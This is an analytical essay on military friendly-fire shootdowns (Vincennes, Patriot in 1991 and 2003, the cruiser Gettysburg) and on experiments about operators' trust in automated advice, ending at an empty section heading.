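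General Crist also proposed testing people's limits, using battle simulations to measure how well crews performed under peak overload and stress. Such tests might have exposed a weakness in the Vincennes's unusual command arrangement, which put an inexperienced officer in charge of coordinating air defence. The crew had practised it on the way across the Pacific, in the Philippines and with a carrier group in the Gulf of Oman, but not under combat stress. Crist thought these drills had given Captain Rogers no reason to foresee that the arrangement would weaken the team in combat.

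Realistic drills could have revealed how a crew goes wrong, but they could hardly have shown that it goes wrong rarely enough. If a crew wrongly engages a fraction f of the airliners it meets, the chance of no mistakes in n encounters is (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that the rate is below f, that chance must be no more than 5%, so the crew needs roughly

n = 3 / f

encounters without a mistake. Showing that a crew would shoot down fewer than one airliner in 1,000 would take about 3,000 flawless encounters. The Gulf had plenty of airliners to practise on, since at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week that July. But no navy can arrange 3,000 gunfights to go with them.

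Officers in the Gulf knew in general terms about the danger to airliners. Rogers and the task force commander had discussed the complicated civilian traffic several times. After the frigate Halyburton caused a near miss on 8 June, air traffic controllers in Dubai protested formally and an American embassy apologised. But the briefing for arriving ships covered no particular routes or timetables, and the task force did not send its ships any airline schedules until 28 June, five days before the shootdown. Crews relied on ships that had served there earlier for what they knew about airliners' transponder codes.

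Crowe justified sending an Aegis cruiser as the best available defence against Silkworm missiles, which could reach a ship within seconds of launch. He also described the deployment as "one of our first experiences with the AEGIS under battle conditions". The Navy had rehearsed for the missile threat but not for the conditions in which the ship met a civilian aircraft. This fits quite well with the prediction that military computers would fail in untested conditions, except that neither the software nor the radar failed.

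### The clock at Dhahran

Patriot's worst failure in the 1991 Gulf War is a useful contrast because the software was plainly at fault. On 25 February, an Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the area never fired, and GAO explained why in a 1992 report.

Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on. The program multiplied that count by one tenth to convert it to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., continue forever. The computer had room for 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, so it lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick.

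That is harmless for a few hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100, and the error had grown to

100 × 3,600 × 10 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

When the radar first detects a possible missile, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where it will be next, and searches for it only in the range gate, a small region around that point. GAO calculated that the clock error had moved the range gate by 687 metres. The radar looked in the wrong place and found nothing, so the computer dropped the track.

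So far, the Patriot case closely fits what Smith and Parnas had described. The designers had expected Patriot to be used in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move often, running for only a few hours at each site. In Saudi Arabia, the Army used it against much faster missiles and left it running for days. Even sceptical operators could do nothing about an error they couldn't see.

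On 11 February, two weeks before the Dhahran attack, the Army received Israeli data showing that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Since the error grows in proportion to time, the shift would reach 50%, enough to lose a Scud, after about 20 hours. Army officials assumed that other users weren't running their batteries for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February warned users that very long running times could cause a shift, without saying how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

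Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in a minute or two. The fault had been unforeseen at first, but by then it was known and had this easy temporary fix, and the soldiers who needed it had not received usable instructions. The clock error prevented Patriot from attempting an interception, though it might have missed even with an accurate clock, given how far the Army later cut its claims of destroyed Scud warheads.

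### What the Army knew about Patriot by 2003

The problems with Mode IV that the Defense Science Board traced to earlier exercises went back further. Mode IV is part of the Mark 12 identification system, and in 1988 an Air Force official told the Los Angeles Times that the Mark 12 did not always work. The Air Force had been working on a replacement, the Mark 15, since the 1970s, but by 1988 it was far behind schedule and a Senate committee was considering whether to keep authorising it. In February 2004, nearly a year after the loss of the Tornado, the Board's task force heard a briefing on a successor called Mode 5, which was still in development.

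The failure on the Tornado may not have been the same as the failures in the exercises. The RAF board suspected a dead power supply, while the Defense Science Board's summary doesn't give the cause of the Mode IV failures in training. But Patriot's computer could not distinguish one cause of a missing reply from another. The exercises had shown that friendly aircraft often failed to reply, and that should have affected how much weight anyone gave to a missing reply.

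If only 1% of friendly aircraft fail to reply and enemies never reply, silence multiplies the odds that a track is an enemy by 100. But the task force counted about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so a silent track would still be a friend by odds of 40 to 1. If 10% of friends fail to reply, those odds rise to 400 to 1. The flight profile therefore had to supply nearly all the evidence that a silent track was a missile, which makes Patriot's broad criteria harder to defend.

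The Army also had some warning about classification from the earlier tests that Hawley and colleagues mentioned. The armed forces had a Joint Combat Identification Evaluation Team, which briefed the task force in October 2003. The published summary gives no figures for how often Patriot crews had "shot down" friendly aircraft in exercises before they did so in Iraq. The Army would look much more negligent if this had happened often than if it had happened only a few times.

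The crowding of Patriot batteries in Iraq was newer, and according to Pike the Army had not trained for it. If Postol is right that overlapping radars created ghost targets, a trial could have revealed them, but it could not have shown that the whole force would almost never mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. By the formula above, proving an error rate below one in 500,000 would take about 1.5 million observations without a mistake.

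By the time a Patriot hit the Hornet, however, the conditions were no longer untested for the Army. A Patriot had shot down the Tornado 11 days earlier, and commanders had chosen to keep launchers on standby as a precaution, but this did not work.

Coyle made a simpler suggestion to SpaceNews, that commanders should tell Patriot crews which aircraft were likely to fly over them. The value of doing so is clear without new software or trials. In the same article, a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said the task force had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. The Navy had said the same of Aegis. Each system was designed for a different war from the one in which it was used.

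### Unforeseen, untried or tolerated

The table sorts the main faults by what people knew before each one mattered.

| Fault | What people knew beforehand | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes: IFF range left on the airfield while a duct carried signals over the horizon | Operators had to move the range by hand, but the inquiry mentions no earlier mix-up | Probably unforeseen |
| Vincennes: judging an airliner during a gunfight | Heavy civilian traffic and a near miss on 8 June | Foreseen but untried |
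| Vincennes: no live altitude on the large screens | Visible to every crew in every exercise | Observed, but apparently not seen as a fault |
| Patriot, 1991: clock error | Nothing until Israeli data arrived two weeks before | Unforeseen, then repaired a day late |
| Patriot, 2003: silent friendly aircraft | Poor results in many exercises | Observed and tolerated |
| Patriot, 2003: aircraft classified as missiles | Errors in earlier tests | Observed and tolerated |
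| Patriot, 2003: false tracks from crowded radars | No training at that density, then frequent false tracks in the war | Untried, then observed |

Some of these judgments are uncertain. A Navy engineer may well have worried about the IFF range setting years before 1988 without the inquiry recording it. "Tolerated" may also be too harsh a word where a repair was slow and expensive, as a new identification system for every aircraft and battery certainly was. Training crews to expect classification errors would have cost far less, so the failure to do it is harder to excuse.

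The prediction best fits the Dhahran clock error and the airliner that appeared during a gunfight. It fits the Tornado shootdown least well, although critics have made more of that case. The Army already knew before the war that transponders fail and that Patriot could misclassify an aircraft. Aegis's early faults followed the course that Parnas and Smith had described, in which use exposes errors and programmers correct them. Exercises also repeatedly exposed the weakness in Mode IV, but it was still there when aircraft flew to Iraq.

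## Experiments on operators' trust in automated advice

Investigators could reconstruct much of what the crews did, but they had to rely on the crews' memories to learn why they did it. In a laboratory, researchers can put many people in front of the same screen, make the computer wrong on purpose and count how many follow its advice. If the operator-trust prediction is right, most people should follow it when they are busy or short of time. Some experiments found this, while others found much more scepticism, and the results seem to depend largely on how the researchers set up the task.

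### Errors in simulated air defence

The Navy's main response to the psychologists who testified to Congress in 1988 was a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), sponsored by the Office of Naval Research. In *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace the programme to the Vincennes and Stark incidents. Kowalski, a German naval researcher who worked on the early tests, describes a laboratory with six workstations that imitated those in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center. The scenarios put a single ship near a coast, with too many contacts to assess in the time available, including several whose intentions were hard to judge.

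Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that experienced officers made some familiar mistakes in the scenarios. They mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, connected earlier events with the wrong track, and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. Some also kept their first judgment of a threat for the whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

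All of these errors have counterparts in the explanations of the Vincennes shootdown, and they occurred in a simulator, where nobody was in danger. This makes it easier to believe that a competent petty officer could report a descent while his console showed a climb. The experiment doesn't establish which error he made, because confused track numbers and fixed first impressions both occurred. Morrison and colleagues also list the errors without saying how often each one happened.

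In *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) sought to identify the decisions that anti-air warfare officers on Aegis cruisers make, and the cues and strategies they use. According to Morrison and colleagues, this work showed that in 87% of the exchanges in which officers sized up a situation, they matched events to something they had seen before, while in only 12% they constructed a new story to explain the evidence. When they chose what to do, they recognised a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement 94% of the time.

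These percentages describe how officers think, not how often they are right. Matching is fast and probably usually works. But the first match matters a great deal, because an officer who recognises an attacking fighter also recognises what he is supposed to do about it. A colleague who calls out "F-14" can supply the first cue just as well as a computer can.

### A better display for the captain

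The TADMUS researchers then built a new display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly describe the aim as reducing the mismatch between how officers think and how the equipment presents data. The designers deliberately left the decisions to people. One panel plotted a contact's altitude and range over time, so officers didn't have to remember them. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. A later version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had requested in 1988.

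Eight expert teams tested an early version of the new display. Each team went through four scenarios in varying order, two with only its usual displays and two with the new one added. At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the new display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not near the end. They were also more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats.

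The teams talked less when they had the new display, mainly because they no longer had to pass sensor data by voice. About a fifth of all communications were attempts to clear something up, and fewer of these concerned speed or altitude when the new display was available. These results are the most relevant to the Vincennes, where Captain Rogers had depended on a crowded voice circuit for speed and altitude. Queries about ambiguous orders, such as those with a wrong track number, increased slightly with the new display, apparently because officers had become more precise about which contact they meant, but the increase was not statistically significant.

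The experiment supports the view that Aegis-era displays made a captain's job harder than necessary. But it involved only eight teams, and the people who tested the display had also designed it. It mainly measured how soon a team noticed important contacts and defended itself, rather than how often a team fired on a harmless aircraft, which is the concern after Flight 655. The officers' opinion that the panel of evidence would help avoid such mistakes is encouraging, but the experiment's main measures did not test it.

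TADMUS also developed training for whole teams, and its researchers reported that training and displays each improved performance. McCarthy and colleagues add that smaller budgets and crews later pushed the Navy towards training aboard ship.

### Students who followed a faulty aid

The TADMUS studies mostly concern people who lose track of correct data. Testing the operator-trust prediction requires a machine that gives wrong advice, and the psychologist Linda Skitka built one for NASA.

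In *Automation*, a report to the agency, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

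The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. This is good evidence for Bainbridge's argument that people are poor monitors of automated systems, because both groups faced the same events on the same gauges.

On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed 3.92 of the six on average, and almost a quarter followed all six. Afterwards, everyone in this group correctly remembered that the gauges were accurate. They also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were.

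So people can follow a machine without trusting it much. Checking takes effort, and these students were busy with the joystick. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. A military crew may also follow a computer it doubts, though the critics of the 1980s tended to assume that operators would believe the computer. This fits Riggs's memory of Patriot operators who wondered whether their targets were real.

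The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Whether that makes it worth having depends on what each mistake costs. On the 88 events where the aid worked, it brought 11.18 more correct responses. Against this, the students missed 2.26 more of the unannounced events and followed 3.92 wrong instructions, on events that the unaided students handled almost perfectly, to judge by their overall score. If a wrongly followed instruction costs k times as much as any other mistake, the aid is worth having only if

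11.18 − 2.26 > 3.92 × k,

which means that k must be below about 2.3. For a ship among airliners, k is probably far higher. For a Patriot battery it could be lower, since a missed missile may kill more people than a mistaken launch.

In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to keep busy. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as individuals did. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference, and neither did telling people they must check. Only explaining automation bias to them beforehand helped, and it reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed but not the number of events they missed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the same findings in an aviation psychology journal.

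Students earning course credit arguably have little reason to care, so Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots who flew with modern computerised cockpits. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect, but those who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues they had expected but that had not been there.

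### What time pressure does

Borning had feared that officers with less time would check less. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, in which people planned cruise missile strikes with an automated tool. The researchers expected people in a hurry to rely on the tool more. Those people did use the tool significantly more often, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in how they solved the problem.

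This is weaker support for Borning than it may seem, because asking a computer for help more often is different from accepting its mistakes. In earlier work on the Navy's Tomahawk missile, Cummings tested a prototype decision aid and found signs of automation bias. She took this as a reason to decide early in design which tasks a computer should not do.

The aircraft identification experiment by Horowitz and Kahn set much tighter time limits. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries and taught them to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by wing and tail shape. Participants then had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft. After answering, most heard a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had finished testing and training. How much people over-relied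 on the algorithm depended on their knowledge of artificial intelligence, and a little knowledge could make them overconfident in it.

### Soldiers and officers

Few of these experiments involved soldiers until recently. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the aircraft task. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 earlier participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

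The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

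The table puts these rates beside those from Skitka's second experiment.

| Group | Share of wrong advice followed |
|---|---|
| Students with the usual instructions | 64% |
| Students told that they must verify | 55% |
| Students taught about automation bias | 43% |
| Young civilians in the aircraft task | 18% |
| West Point cadets in the aircraft task | 8% |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap between the students and the cadets. Skitka's students were doing several things at once, and the aid told them what to do before they had formed a view. The cadets had one picture to look at and gave an answer before they heard any advice. People don't like to change an answer they have just given, which would make them less likely to follow advice, whether good or bad.

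Kahn and colleagues also conclude that rejecting good advice was far more common than following bad advice. They put it at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. These figures are doubtful as a measure of distrust. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions supplied an algorithm's advice, so one would expect about

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

such trials in all. The analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the algorithm merely agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who was right from the start would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues do concede that people may have kept their answers out of confidence in themselves.

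The comparison between cadets and civilians is more useful, but it can't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets also knew more about artificial intelligence, had volunteered, and took the test three years after the civilians did.

A larger study provides stronger evidence against automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a system that recommends military targets. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on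 Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

An important limitation is that the experiments compared trust in a machine with trust in people. Someone can trust a computer less than an intelligence officer and still approve too many of the computer's mistakes. Answering questions about a strike is also easier than deciding on one during a war. Early press reports suggested that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, had only seconds for each decision, although Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

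*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical systems for advising on strategy. The officers trusted a system more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if people kept some control over it, and if it was under international oversight. This is evidence that officers don't approve of blind deference, but Skitka's students followed their aid even though they knew it was fallible.

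### The Patriot crews

A Patriot crew's situation was closer to that of Skitka's students than to the cadets'. The computer's symbol was the first thing an operator learned about a contact, so he had no earlier judgment to defend. He was also watching other tracks, and checking took an extra step. The low rates at West Point are therefore a poor guide to what Patriot crews would have done in 2003.

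Even so, only the Vincennes shootdown closely resembles these experiments. Skitka's students always had an accurate gauge to look at, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no comparable way to check the computer.

Echo Battery's launch at the Hornet is a better match, if Riggs's sources were right about the tab that showed a track's speed. Skitka distinguishes between people who never look at contrary evidence and people who see it but give it too little weight. Echo's crew apparently never saw the speed. A practical remedy would be to display it next to the symbol so that nobody has to ask for it. The success of the Navy's experimental display gives some reason to think this would help.

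The experiments also cast doubt on some obvious safeguards. Two people sat in each Patriot control station, but Skitka's pairs did no better than individuals. Her reminders to verify the automated advice had no effect. The Army's later Weapon Safe control may work better than a reminder, because nothing launches without an operator's consent. None of these experiments tested the kind of mistake that Hawley attributes to the officer at the command centre, since every participant knew what pressing the button would do.

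Another finding makes the Patriot shootdowns slightly harder to explain as automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more such errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot had been showing its crews false missiles throughout the war, so they should have been warier than most. Echo's crew may have fired because the symbol looked unlike the false tracks they had learned to ignore.

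### The Vincennes crew

The Vincennes's consoles showed the correct altitude, but the men advising Rogers reported a wrong one. Automation bias can't explain this. The TADMUS tests suggest two better explanations. The crew may have confused one number with another, or they may have decided that the aircraft was a threat and stopped revising that view. The second explanation is close to what the Navy's experts called scenario fulfillment.

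The airline pilots who remembered absent cues made their mistake when they described their decisions afterwards, while the tactical information coordinator reported a descent as it was supposedly happening. The pilots' error is therefore weaker support for scenario fulfillment than it first appears. It is more useful for understanding why so much of the crew's testimony disagreed with the tapes.

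The Israeli results give little support to the view, taken by Kahn and colleagues in their 2024 comparison of the Vincennes and Patriot cases, that the Vincennes crew was biased against the machine. The Israeli participants knew where their information came from, so we can infer little from their preference for human sources about an officer who never looked at his read-out.

A defender of the operator-trust prediction can reply that Aegis had shaped the crew's expectations long before anyone mentioned a descent. People had labelled the airliner an assumed enemy and then an F-14, but Aegis displayed those labels beside accurate radar data and sent them to other ships. Some officers in the TADMUS experiments kept their first assessment regardless of new information, which shows how damaging an early label can be.

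This reply has some merit, but it changes the prediction, because the danger would then come from any confident early label, including one a sailor wrote on a plotting board. To show that the computer made the label more persuasive, an experimenter would have to give crews the same false label and tell half of them that it came from a machine and the other half that it came from a colleague.

The aircraft task comes fairly close to that test. The source of the advice, an algorithm or a human analyst, made no significant difference to how often the cadets changed their answers. They changed them nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. If naval officers behave the same way, the reputation of Aegis could well have influenced Commander Carlson on the Sides and Admiral Less in Bahrain, but a human source with an equally good reputation would have influenced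 them about as much.

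## Comparison with shootdowns by other crews and weapons

The nearest substitute for repeating the Vincennes's engagement with an older radar is to check whether crews who faced the same kind of decision with other equipment made the same mistakes.

### Sicily and Pearl Harbor

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) compares the Vincennes shootdown with a Second World War disaster. On the night of 11 July 1943, 144 American transport planes carrying 2,000 paratroopers flew low over the invasion beaches of Sicily. German bombers had attacked the fleet there all day and returned that evening. More than 5,000 guns, on ships and ashore, opened fire on the transports. The fire destroyed 23 planes and badly damaged 37, and 229 paratroopers were killed, wounded or missing.

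The transports were following an agreed corridor and showing amber recognition lights. General George Patton had ordered that every unit concerned be told they were coming, but the warning never reached some units. The gunners could see the exhaust flames, and some mistook the paratroopers for mines on parachutes. The gunners realized their mistake only when a transport crashed near a destroyer.

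No computer had classified those planes. The gunners expected another raid and mistook the transports for one, which is very close to what the Navy's experts later called scenario fulfillment. The guns destroyed or badly damaged 42% of the transports. That is a far higher rate than for Patriot, which shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, but the transports were extremely exposed because they were flying slowly a few hundred feet above 5,000 guns.

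The article also describes Pearl Harbor, where expectations led the Americans to make two opposite errors in one morning. When radar first detected the Japanese attackers, the Americans took them for a flight of 12 B-17 bombers due from the mainland. The real B-17s arrived during the attack, and American anti-aircraft batteries fired at them, although the bombers were visible from the ground.

### Five cases since 1983

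Wartime gunners are a rather distant comparison, so the table lists five later cases in which crews had radar, radio and usually IFF. In four cases someone fired at the wrong aircraft, and in the other a crew failed to fire.

| Case | Automated functions | Who identified the target | Time available | Cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Few: ground radar guided a fighter to the target | Soviet commanders on the ground | About two hours, but only minutes at the end | Commanders assumed it was a spy plane and did too little to check |
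| Frigate Stark, 1987 (did not fire) | Radar-warning equipment, and a gun that could fire by itself but was on standby | The ship's officers | About ten minutes | Poor readiness and a late reaction |
| Two US Black Hawks, 1994 | Radar and IFF queries | Two fighter pilots, by eye | About eight minutes | Failures of command, communication, coordination and identification |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752, 2020 | Detection and tracking | The operator of an Iranian missile battery | About ten seconds, by Iran's account | Misaligned radar, lost contact with headquarters, and a launch without permission |
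| US Navy F/A-18 hit by the cruiser Gettysburg, 2024 | Aegis tracking, data links and IFF | The cruiser's crew and captain | Unclear; two launches within about a minute | The captain's poor grasp of the situation, little joint training, faulty IFF and data links |

Korean Air Lines 007 strayed over Soviet territory because its own crew made a mistake with the automation. They had left the autopilot holding a fixed heading, or had engaged the navigation system too late, and did not notice for about five hours. A Soviet fighter shot the airliner down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people aboard. The International Civil Aviation Organization concluded in 1993 that the Soviet commanders had assumed it was an American reconnaissance aircraft. The fighter's pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, later said that he had seen two rows of windows and known that it was a civilian type of plane. He didn't tell his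 ground controllers, and they didn't ask. The Soviet commanders had a pilot close enough to look and much more time than Captain Rogers, but they didn't use either to identify the plane.

The Black Hawk shootdown is even harder to blame on a computer. Two American F-15 pilots flew past the helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot both down. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) cites the case, in which 26 people died, as proof that visual identification can fail, though Admiral Fogarty had considered it the only sure method. Controllers in an AWACS aircraft had earlier tracked the helicopters as friendly but did not stop the attack. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, notes that a GAO review found a chain of failures behind the shootdown.

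The Stark's crew made the opposite mistake when they watched an Iraqi aircraft approach and did not treat it as a threat until its missiles were about to hit. Their Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot at incoming missiles without an operator, was on standby. An operator had also silenced the audible alarm on the radar-warning equipment because it went off so often. More automation might have saved some of the 37 sailors who died. But in February 1991 the frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx on automatic when the battleship Missouri released chaff to decoy an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the chaff, a mistake a human operator would probably not have made, and hit the Missouri, though nobody died.

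Flight 752 is the closest match to Flight 655. An Iranian battery shot the airliner down just after it left Tehran, killing 176 people, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran's investigators said the crew had moved the battery and failed to realign its radar, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from somewhere else. As with the IFF range on the Vincennes, the false reading came from a setting that people had to adjust by hand. The evidence is much weaker than the Vincennes's tapes because it comes from the state that fired, and a Canadian government team found that Iran had left much unexplained.

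### The cruiser Gettysburg

The Gettysburg carried a newer version of Aegis, the Vincennes's weapon system. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* calls this version far more advanced and says the ship could combine data from many sensors and other units. If immature technology had caused the trouble in 1988, 36 years of improvement should have helped.

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, whose jets were returning from strikes on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser fired one missile at each of two Super Hornets within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.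 The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for Houthi cruise missiles. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing stale replies and sometimes not showing Mode 5, the successor to Mode IV. The sailors on watch did not know it was failing. Link 16, the data link that shares aircraft positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

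The Navy's public explanation was mostly about people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, a crew that did not challenge its captain forcefully enough, and poor cohesion in the group. It does not mention the IFF. Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board", and another said the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. The Navy could say in 1988 that Aegis had functioned as designed, but in 2024 the system had not.

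This makes the Gettysburg better evidence for the automation prediction than the Vincennes. Working IFF would have identified the jets as friendly. The shootdown also supports the operator-trust prediction. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. There was evidence against firing. The investigators thought the captain's decision was wrong on the "totality of information" available to him, and the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had called a missile.

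This case calls for caution because the published report is heavily redacted, and press accounts of it don't make clear whether a person or the computer first classified the jets as missiles. The crew also had mistaken beliefs that did not come from a machine. They thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and their captain was surprised to learn that some strike jets had stayed up to defend the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A crew with a much simpler radar and the same beliefs might well have fired too.

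At least aboard this ship, the IFF fault does not fit very well with the prediction that systems would fail under conditions in which they had not been tested. Sailors had seen the IFF fail repeatedly, and nobody had properly reported the problem up the chain of command. That is closer to the Army's tolerance of poor Mode IV results before 2003 than to a surprise in battle.

### Unsettled cases from Ukraine and the war with Iran

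Some recent incidents look relevant, but their causes have not been established. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced on 2 March 2026 that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, two days into the war with Iran. All six airmen survived. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, but also mentioned a press report that blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

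The evidence since then points to the fighter. TWZ examined a video that appears to show an F/A-18 firing at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) also attributes all three losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If that is right, a person within sight of the aircraft made the same mistake three times. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to TWZ that ground controllers might have led the Kuwaiti pilot to see what he wanted to see, but thought even this barely plausible. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) asked why IFF had not prevented the shots, since both types of aircraft carry it. Without an investigation's findings, the case isn't evidence for or against any explanation. It does show the risk of assigning blame early, because commentators again blamed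 a computerised weapon within days, as the Washington Post had in July 1988.

On 4 December 2026 another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, quote Central Command's preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting", which does not cover who or what identified the F-16. The reports that a Ukrainian Patriot shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024 are even weaker evidence, and Trench Art calls them unconfirmed.

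*Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concludes with moderate to high confidence that a Patriot interceptor launched by American forces exploded low over a residential district on 9 March, during the Iran war. The explosion damaged homes, but this accident differs from the shootdowns because nothing suggests that anyone had mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy.

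### The engagements nobody publishes

All of these cases are known because something went badly wrong. Crews who hold their fire on a doubtful contact rarely make the news, and neither do most near misses. Early reports about the Gettysburg concentrated on the jet it hit, and the fuller account of the other two came out with the investigation a year later. According to Business Insider, a German warship fired at an American drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, and its missiles missed only because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

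Exposure is just as big a problem. To say that automated weapons are more dangerous, one needs to know how often they had a chance to make a mistake. Let s be the share of known mistaken shootdowns that involved highly automated weapons, and a the share of all opportunities for such a mistake that arose with those weapons. If every mistake is equally likely to become known, the risk with automated weapons, as a multiple of the risk with others, is

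k = [s / (1 − s)] ÷ [a / (1 − a)].

Suppose that half of the known shootdowns involved automated weapons. If such weapons had a tenth of the opportunities, they are nine times as dangerous as other weapons (k = 9), but if they had nine tenths, they are only a ninth as dangerous (k = 1/9). Nobody has published a figure for a, the automated weapons' share of opportunities. It has surely grown since the 1980s as navies and armies have replaced older equipment, so automated weapons would appear in more shootdowns even if they had become no more dangerous.

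The comparison depends heavily on the denominator. A crew can only mistake a friendly aircraft that is there, so the rate should be measured against friendly flights nearby, but the number of those near the Navy's ships is unknown. Measured against attacks instead, the Navy had one friendly-fire incident in the more than 200 that the Houthis had attempted by the time of the Gettysburg incident, or less than 0.5%. Patriot had two shootdowns for nine threatening missiles in 2003, or 22%, which makes the Navy's rate look more than 40 times lower. Luck also matters with such small numbers. Two shootdowns in one war are compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 if Patriot fought the same war many times.

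By October, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed 81 American aircraft reported lost or damaged in operations against Iran. Friendly fire accounted for three of them, all F-15Es. That is less than 4% of the aircraft listed, but three of the four F-15Es destroyed. The list relies on news reports and official statements, and it omits friendly aircraft that someone targeted but did not fire on.

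### Frequency, speed and correction

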